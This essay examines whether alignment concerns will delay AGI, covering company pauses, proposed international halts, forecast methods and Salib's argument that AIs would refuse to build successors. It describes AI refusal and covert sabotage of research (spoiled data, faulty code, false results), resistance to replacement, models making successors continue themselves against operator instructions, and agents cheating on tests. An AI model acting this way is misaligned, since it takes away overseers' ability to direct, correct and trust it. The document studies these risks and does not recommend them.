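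The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Their release shows how little a delay at one company changes what is available to customers. It doesn't show that Google took advantage of the delay, because Google had presumably trained the models before it knew of Anthropic's decision.

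Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew its original schedule, and that the company released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something on its schedule, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

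According to the same blog, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. A company that has lost its lead is less able to wait the next time, and Anthropic's new policy also gives it less obligation to wait.

The effect of the 14-day rule depends on how many more models come before AGI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the period hopelessly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to between a year and a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could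 still use the previous model while they waited.

Anthropic defends its part in the AI race as a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to companies that compete with it for staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this sometimes works, but argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also encourages the others to pursue it. If so, Anthropic could speed its rivals up more than it slows them down by persuading them to be careful.

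### Government positions

A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind all the American companies, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. President Trump has shown little interest in slowing them. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

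On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It could make companies more careful, but it doesn't assure any of them that their rivals will wait.

On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. The channel could help the two governments handle an accident, and the dialogue could lead to limits later, but neither commits them to slowing down.

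Even if Congress limited how fast American companies could develop AI, Chinese companies could keep working. Amodei estimates that they are at most 6 to 12 months behind, so an American law alone might not gain the year or two he wants. That may be one reason he also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If these restrictions slowed Chinese companies, American companies could delay longer.

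Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition, according to comments quoted by Freedom Bunker. Fewer competitors might, however, make a delay easier to maintain. Le Pogam also thinks Amodei has no plan for making sure regulators behave well.

A government could go further and take over AGI development itself, which would remove domestic competition. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that an American project of this kind keep the option of abandoning rapid development if it finds it can't align its systems. She would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. But she expects such a project to exist mainly to reach AGI before America's adversaries, so its leaders would be under pressure not to slow down.

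### A long international halt

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose an agreement to impose the kind of worldwide stop that Yudkowsky said would be necessary. The agreement would last until researchers could develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would halt progress before anyone built AGI capable of automating AI research, so it would also delay the first AGI.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and persuade or pressure other countries to join. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train R1, and Epoch AI's data includes a speculative estimate that GPT-5 used about 66 times that limit.

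To enforce the limits, governments would track the specialised chips that large training runs need. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have access to the chips. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects by checking chip supplies and electricity use and listening to whistleblowers.

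Limits on computing alone wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms get more from the same number of operations. If the computing needed for a given result halved each year, then after six years a training run at the legal limit would achieve about what a run of GPT-5's size achieves now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research. This ban would be harder to verify than one on large computing centres, since a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm.

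They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that it would give up America's lead, forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think these drawbacks are justified because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

Their main reason is that they don't expect developers to solve alignment in time. But they note that others might support a halt out of fear of unemployment, war or the misuse of AI. If those fears brought about the agreement, AGI would be delayed by decades, and only part of that delay would be due to the alignment problem.

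### Whether holding back would be a mistake

Those who favour racing often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with two countries that each receive 3 units of benefit if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0.

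Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out how much danger a race adds. They list several possible catastrophes, including takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, and a war started by a country that fears its enemy is about to win. Any of these could harm the winner too. They also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the rest.

If any race, even by one country, is dangerous enough to lower every payoff by 1.5, racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing too is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth −1.5. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in five.

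Racing can therefore cause the behaviour it is meant to guard against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing might be justified against a rival certain to race, but in 2025 they didn't think China was certain to do so. They recommend cooperation, possibly with carefully designed deterrence, to make both sides more likely to hold back.

Opponents of a delay also argue that slowing AI slows alignment research. Researchers need capable models to study, and may need still more capable ones to help. If alignment advanced only when capability did, a pause would stop both and gain nothing. Amodei, however, thinks current models already offer researchers "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The experiments with automated alignment research, which used existing models to find new training methods, support his view. But researchers would probably have to wait for much stronger systems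 before they could work on problems that appear only in those systems.

A pause might also be followed by unusually fast progress. A two-year pause might stop large training runs but not work on chips and algorithms. If improvements in both together kept cutting the cost of a fixed AI workload fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated, then by the end of the pause the money that pays for a training run today would buy the equivalent of one sixteen times as large. The first company to resume could make up some of the lost time, so AGI would arrive less than two years late, and developers would have less time to correct mistakes between one model and the next.

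Lifland reports that Amodei's November essay called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The delay could then last only as long as the American lead plus any time gained by slowing China down.

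## Whether AI systems would hold back from building their successors

Even if no company or government agreed to wait, the AI systems that help with the research might hold it up. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI asked to build a more capable AI would face the alignment problem itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The AI has goals, and it chooses actions that serve them.
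2. A more capable successor might have different goals, and would be better at getting its way.
3. The AI can't yet make sure that a successor will share its goals.
4. It therefore has reason to refuse to build one, to warn people against it, or to stall.

Salib writes of AI systems "fearing" their successors, but says this can be a metaphor for how a goal-seeking system would act.

The more common view is that AI systems would not hold back. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib answers that being smarter helps only if the smarter system still has that goal. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with a brain implant that few people would accept, because it would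 raise their IQ but make them want to kill their loved ones.

An AI would reason this way only if it judged the future by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the ability to modify itself is harmless in an agent if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and evaluates them by its current goals. An agent that judged the result by its later goals might switch to something easier to achieve, and it would not object to a successor with different goals either.

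### Why an AI can't simply copy its goals

An AI seems to have an advantage over people here, because it could train its successor with the same scoring formula that its own developers used. Salib replies that the formula differs from the goals it produces. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

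Suppose an AI rewarded for making paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of parameters, and people have the same problem with AI systems now. Gradual change would be no safer. Salib told readers of a shorter version of the paper that an AI whose values had drifted would want to keep the new ones.

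His argument is weaker for improvements that need no new training, such as running exact copies or using faster chips. He points out that an AI that values the metal it bends itself would regard a copy as a competitor, that building a chip factory would attract attention, and that a mind running very fast might develop new priorities. But AI companies already buy the chips and run thousands of copies. Those copies could speed up research even if they all objected to training a successor.

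An AI would hold back from building a successor only while it could improve AI and see the danger, but couldn't yet align the result. For this to happen, alignment must be the last of these three abilities to appear, as it is in two of the six possible orders. Salib thinks it will come last, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon themselves.

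### The Löbian obstacle

Premise 3 has a counterpart in mathematical logic, the problem of determining when an AI would approve the construction of another AI much like itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares developed it further in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

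They imagined a very cautious AI. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only when it has a proof that something else is at least as good. The difficulty arises when the AI considers building a successor that works in the same way:

1. The AI can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do. If it could, it would already be as smart.
2. It does know that the successor will act only on what it can prove.
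3. To approve the successor, the AI therefore has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true.
4. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI must use those rules to show that the rules themselves never prove anything false.
5. No consistent set of rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this.

The last step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a system can prove the sentence "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. A system that could prove such a sentence for every *S* could therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1. An AI using such a system could prove any successor safe, however dangerous. The cautious AI avoids this only if it cannot approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does, even an obviously safe one, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

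An AI can avoid the problem by building a successor with slightly weaker rules, since it can use its own stronger rules to show that the weaker ones are reliable. But each generation must then have weaker rules than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which an AI could rewrite itself only seven times. They also describe a better method, which lets an AI keep rewriting itself indefinitely if it needs to trust its successors only about certain kinds of claim. One such claim is that the AI does not destroy the world up to a given time, however distant.

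Too much trust in its later self causes an AI to fail in a different way. Suppose the AI's goal is for someone or something to press a button at any time. The AI reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is safe to wait. Its later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

These results don't show that a real AI would refuse to build a successor. In an abstract quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares write that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. People hire colleagues and raise children without proving anything about them, and an AI could likewise accept a successor that was probably safe.

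Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They prove that certain agents that reason this way would not prefer to modify themselves. One of their proofs assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against one another, and they concede that the proof relies on this assumption too heavily. Using probabilities does not remove every difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system based on them had the button problem in almost the same form.

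An AI could still use proofs where they are practical. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, suggests that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof that the change preserves some property. That could work for properties someone can state exactly, such as never deleting a certain file, but nobody can yet state an AI's goals that precisely.

### How current models treat their successors

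Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI systems to help build their successors, so refusals can't be common enough to stop the work. In the experiments with automated alignment research, Claude Sonnet 5 helped train a more capable model, and the agents that cheated did so mostly to get higher scores, which would be surprising if the systems were trying to slow the work.

Salib's first premise requires an AI to have goals about what happens after its successor takes over, and current models may lack such goals. A model that works around its restrictions to finish a task may have no goal beyond that task. If the task is to train a better model, such an AI has reason to do it well.

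*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained variants of models to think of themselves in different ways, for example as a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences, and examined what the variants did with a successor. Models without this training handed the successor to the operator, whose instructions they were following, 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves the other 4%.

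The variants that identified with a family, a goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of cases, against the operator's instruction, and left it to the operator in 41–46%. When variants could influence how the successor was built, they usually tried to give it their own idea of what it was.

The researchers had trained these self-concepts into the variants, so the 4% is a better guide to ordinary models than the 48%. The results also concern whom the successor would serve, not how often a model would refuse to build one. But they suggest that an AI that cares about its successor's goals may agree to build it and try to influence those goals, a response that Salib's argument leaves out.

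### Why building may be better than refusing

A small calculation shows when that would make sense. Give a successor that shares the AI's goals a value of 1 and one that doesn't a value of 0. Let *v* be the value to the AI of having no successor at all, and *p* the chance that a successor it built would share its goals. If the AI refuses, there is a chance *q* that somebody else builds a successor with other goals anyway. Building is then the better choice if

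*p* > (1 − *q*) × *v*.

Suppose *v* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.4. An AI that could prevent any successor by refusing should refuse. If there is an even chance that someone else would go ahead, refusing is worth only 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the AI should build. Today *q*, the chance that someone else would go ahead, is probably high, because a company whose model refused could use another model or its own staff. Companies also retire old models, which lowers *v* for an AI that can pursue its goals only while it is running.

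Salib recognises that rivalry could force an AI to build a successor, but thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do. They might be able to show one another their code, identical copies could infer one another's plans, and at first there might be only a few systems able to improve AI. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives some mathematical support to the idea that sharing code could help. Two programs that can read each other's code may each follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will". A version of Löb's theorem implies that, with enough computing power, both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

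Salib notes that his proposal depends on the code being comprehensible. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and reading a network's parameters reveals little about what it will do. Copies of one model might reach the same decision without reading each other's parameters, but if they all refused to build a successor, the company could still retrain them.

Open refusal is also unlikely to last, because a company would retrain or replace a model that declined its research tasks. Developers can train reluctance into a model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), one trained model answers that its role is not "to work towards my own self improvement or progress". But developers can also remove this reluctance, so it delays AGI only if they choose to keep it.

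A warning could have more effect than a refusal if people believed it. An AI aligned with its developers might tell them that it couldn't make its successor safe, and they could then choose to wait. But developers have heard similar warnings from their own employees and have mostly continued.

### When this could delay AGI itself

Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability if AI systems can influence it. He defines human ability much as AGI is usually defined, but with an average person as the standard instead of a professional. AGI by that standard would already exist when the plateau began, so the plateau would delay superintelligence. In their forecast, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a 90% chance that early AGIs would not stall progress.

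Refusal could delay the first AGI only if AI systems were already doing much of the remaining research. That could happen if a system became an excellent AI researcher while still poor at law or medicine. To refuse, the system would also need to understand its own situation and care about the future. Narrower systems with no awareness of having goals would have no reason to object, and Salib notes that people might use such systems to improve AI.

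The delay would depend on how much the company relied on the AI that refused. Suppose AI makes research five times as fast, and AGI is a year away at that speed. If every AI system stopped helping, people would need five years to finish the work, so AGI would arrive four years late. If the company could return to an older, cooperative model that made research three times as fast, the work would take 20 months and AGI would arrive eight months late. At present the delay would be much shorter, because people still direct most of the research and could do more of it themselves.

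Covert stalling might last longer than open refusal, because it could look like ordinary failure. Salib suggests that AI systems could spoil researchers' data, add faults to their code or produce false results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI that wanted to preserve itself and knew a new version would replace it might act against people even if it wasn't sure its plan would work. If a company discovered such sabotage, it would have to check which earlier results it could still trust, and might have to repeat months of research.

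## How published forecasts count alignment

Forecasters usually publish a date for AGI without saying how much of the wait they attribute to alignment, but a few show their calculations in enough detail for readers to work this out.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, held an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting competitions.

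The contest set a high standard for AGI, which had to be able to learn nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that AGI must also be widely used. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the results. They then did the same for 2100. For each condition, the last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the overall chance for 2043 if that condition were certain.

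| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 | Overall chance for 2043 if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% | 0.7% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | Not counted | 1.0% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% | 0.6% |
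| Early AGIs do not delay progress | 90% | 95% | 0.4% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% | 0.4% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% | |

The forecast for 2043 would hardly change if nobody chose to slow AI down. If AI were certain to avoid both regulation and delay by early AGIs, the overall chance would rise from 0.4% to about 0.6%. If running costs were certain to be low enough, it would rise to about 2.5%. The first five conditions, which are technical and industrial, bring the chance down to about 1% by themselves.

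Only part of the 30% chance that people derail progress relates to alignment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought people might do so because they feared extinction, but also because they feared for their jobs, objected to companies owning and deleting thinking machines, or wanted to stop a rival country from getting ahead. If fear of misaligned AI accounted for half of the 30%, removing it would raise the overall chance to just under 0.5%. The 10% chance of delay by early AGIs is more closely related to alignment, since it includes cases where AI systems warn people of the danger or fear their own successors.

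None of the ten conditions requires developers to learn how to align an AGI. If a company needed two extra years for that work, the calculation would leave out that delay, unless the reader counted alignment as part of inventing the algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included people's reactions to the alignment problem but not the time needed to solve it.

Deliberate delay lowers a forecast by more percentage points when the forecaster is optimistic about the technology, because the two conditions together cut the chance of AGI by 37% whatever the other figures are. If each of the five technical estimates is doubled, up to a maximum of 100%, the chance of AGI by 2043 is about 9% with the two conditions and 14% without them. For 2100, removing them raises the chance from 41% to 48%.

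Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They warn against overlooking other routes to the same result and against forgetting that each estimate must assume the earlier conditions have come true. They illustrate the second mistake with the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the contest as six stages with even odds at each. A candidate who had survived five stages would have had a better than even chance in the sixth.

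They believe they avoided both mistakes, but their two conditions about deliberate delay may overlap. An early AGI that wanted to slow progress might persuade governments to regulate, and the table could then count the same delay twice.

### How the other assumptions have fared

The 16% probability given to the running-cost condition, which lowers the forecast more than any other, now looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than human brains and that hardware would improve by at most a factor of about 100 in fifteen years. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have to come from an AGI that needed much less computing than a brain. Genewein and colleagues later estimated that the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, counting better algorithms as well as better chips. At that rate, a gap of 100,000 closes in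 a little over eight years. But nobody knows how much computing an AGI needs, so this doesn't show what the probability should have been.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that early AI would speed up research enough to remove the other obstacles. They compared it with steam engines, electricity and computer chips, which had each helped people make more of the same technology while growth remained gradual. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. That is well short of the sudden takeoff Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were arguing against, but it weakens their comparison with steam engines.

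Robots and wide deployment matter only because the contest set such a high standard. Most definitions of AGI require neither. A reader who adjusts for all this will get a much higher chance than 0.4%, mostly without changing their views on alignment.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation to become much more likely as AGI approached. Governments have not yet slowed AI development much, and companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. But the forecast period has seventeen years left, and a single long ban could still decide whether AGI arrives in that time.

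### Forecasts that assume no deliberate delay

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates do not account for deliberate delay. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that they had previously been unclear about this. Their technical notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how much governments or companies might slow it down.

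This condition excludes the case where a company chooses to wait, but not the case where a technical problem makes AI less useful. Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck for an automated coder, meaning that AI systems might have the narrow skill to write any program before they had the judgement and honesty to work without people.

Halstead pointed out that the group's forecast already allows for some of this. Its main method extrapolates coding uplift, and an AI that rewrites tests or misreports its work speeds programmers up less, so past alignment problems have lowered the trend. The same applies to METR's time horizons, which normally count an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. Extrapolating these trends assumes that alignment problems will keep reducing AI's usefulness by about the same proportion.

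That assumption fails if skill and alignment are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without the other. If developers could improve skill quickly but alignment only slowly, uplift would rise quickly at first, and then alignment would limit it.

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift will take 21 months to rise from 2 to 20. If alignment became the limit when uplift reached 5, and each later doubling of uplift's excess over 1 took ten months instead of five, the whole rise would take about 32 months and the automated coder would arrive 11 months later. The starting point and size of the slowdown are invented for this example, but it shows that a forecaster can expect a delay of about a year without expecting anyone to stop work.

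Alignment was one of several reasons Halstead gave an early date a lower probability than the model did. Others included rough data and unknown obstacles. Eli Lifland adjusted mainly for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo knew of no further consideration strong enough to move his forecast far from the model's.

The group's newest forecast has a similar condition. In November, all the forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Before November, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research,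 not because they had become more hopeful about alignment.

### From a conditional date to an expected one

A forecaster can predict very early AGI on this condition and still campaign for a delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, which recommends an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, as saying that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan is meant to address the danger of losing control of AI, as well as job losses, concentrated power and governments' lack of time to prepare.

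The people who wrote the plan do not expect it to happen. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about the plan.

Halstead's forecast for an automated coder, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, illustrates how much a possible slowdown could change a published date. A 20% chance of a slowdown that delays the automated coder until after 2035 would lower the chance by January 2030 to 48% and move the median from somewhat before that date to the second half of 2030. With a 5% chance of such a slowdown, the figure for January 2030 would be 57% and the median would stay before that date.

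This makes forecasts harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts when a panel would agree that AGI exists, so their dates may include some deliberate delay that the AI Futures dates exclude. That delay could explain a little of the seventeen-year gap between the two groups, but it could explain most of the gap only if the experts were nearly certain of a very long slowdown.

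Some of the Institute's questions are about what other experts will think, so the answers show even less about an expert's own reasons. In the results discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. An expert can make that estimate without deciding whether the alignment problem will delay AI developers.

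Two older models that forecasters have drawn on also omit the time that alignment takes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI. It compares several guesses at the computing needed for training, some based on the human brain, with falling costs, better algorithms and growing budgets. Tom Davidson's 2023 report simulates how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it, with AI itself speeding up research. Either model could reflect caution indirectly, through lower spending, but neither has a separate variable for alignment research that must finish first.

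### What AI researchers said about alignment

In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, many researchers rated alignment as hard and important, but those ratings don't by themselves show that they expect it to delay artificial general intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. In autumn 2023, some of them were given a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 36% thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI and 21% thought it was much harder; 41% called it very important and 13% called it one of the most important problems in the field.

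Alignment could be a hard problem without delaying AGI. The survey had no questions about whether alignment would take longer than the rest of the work on AGI, or whether anyone would wait for it. Respondents generally thought that working on alignment at the time was no more valuable than working on other problems. People who believed alignment was the main thing delaying AI would probably have answered differently.

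The questions about dates excluded most of the ways alignment could cause a delay. For high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science continued without major disruption. For individual tasks, respondents had to estimate when a well-funded laboratory could build the system within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether it would. A researcher who expected a worldwide ban could therefore have given the same date as one who expected a race.

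Grace and colleagues also asked what had driven past progress. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. They thought all five had contributed substantially, cheaper computing most of all. Alignment was not on the list, so respondents could not say whether it had helped or hindered progress.

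Other answers suggest that many respondents expect very capable systems to arrive before alignment problems are solved. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought such systems would frequently surprise people. The median respondent gave only about an even chance that at least some of the best systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

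Respondents also disagreed about whether a delay would be good. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect every project equally, so that no rival would gain from their caution. About 35% preferred slower progress, including 5% who wanted it much slower, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress.

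The dates depend heavily on wording. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, but gave machines able to do every occupation a 50% chance only by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the dates. Asking when a milestone would reach a given probability, instead of how likely it was by a given year, cut the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence from 34 years to 17. These effects are far larger than most delays people attribute to alignment.

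Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked almost all the same questions as the 2022 survey, yet the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and researchers saw AI become much more capable, but nobody solved alignment.

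### The reasons forecasters give more often

Forecasters explaining their dates talk more about whether developers can build AGI than about whether they can align it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their earlier scenario, in which AI companies automate their research by 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. They also expected progress to slow because training compute and the number of human researchers would grow less quickly, though AI's own contribution might make up for it.

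That contribution is one of the main points of disagreement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most expected AI to move gradually from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. People who share a worry about losing control of AI can evidently still disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because they disagree about how much each improvement speeds up the next.

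Reliability is another common reason for later forecasts. *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, January 2026), a Romanian article based on a report in The Guardian, quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist. He said many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He also thought AI would need many more practical skills and that real-world inertia would delay a complete change in society.

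*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly AI is becoming more reliable. Experienced workers evaluated AI output more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

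Those rates are high for single tasks but could be low for long projects. If a project has ten tasks that must all succeed, a 97% success rate per task gives a 74% chance of finishing, and an 88% rate gives 28%. A forecaster could therefore accept the trend and still expect AI to need close supervision in 2030. Improvements in reliability would end that need sooner.

Some of what forecasters call unreliability may be misalignment, since a single bad result seldom shows which of the two caused it. Forecasters may therefore account for some of the delay from misalignment without using the word, but the reasons they give don't show how much.

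Others think AI still lacks a necessary method. Trent Kannegieter, in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), criticised Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI could arrive by 2027. He argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar situations, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. His evidence about reasoning was ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model had scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

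That example is now out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of the puzzles. Kannegieter may still be right about 2027, but a forecaster who relied on the puzzles would have had to move the date earlier as scores rose. A new method can also remove an apparent limit quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that models suddenly got better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, and that researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

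Forecasters also move their dates earlier for reasons unrelated to alignment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives one researcher's reasons for expecting faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. He had come to think that better scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and organise long tasks, would make existing models much more useful, and that this would speed up AI research.

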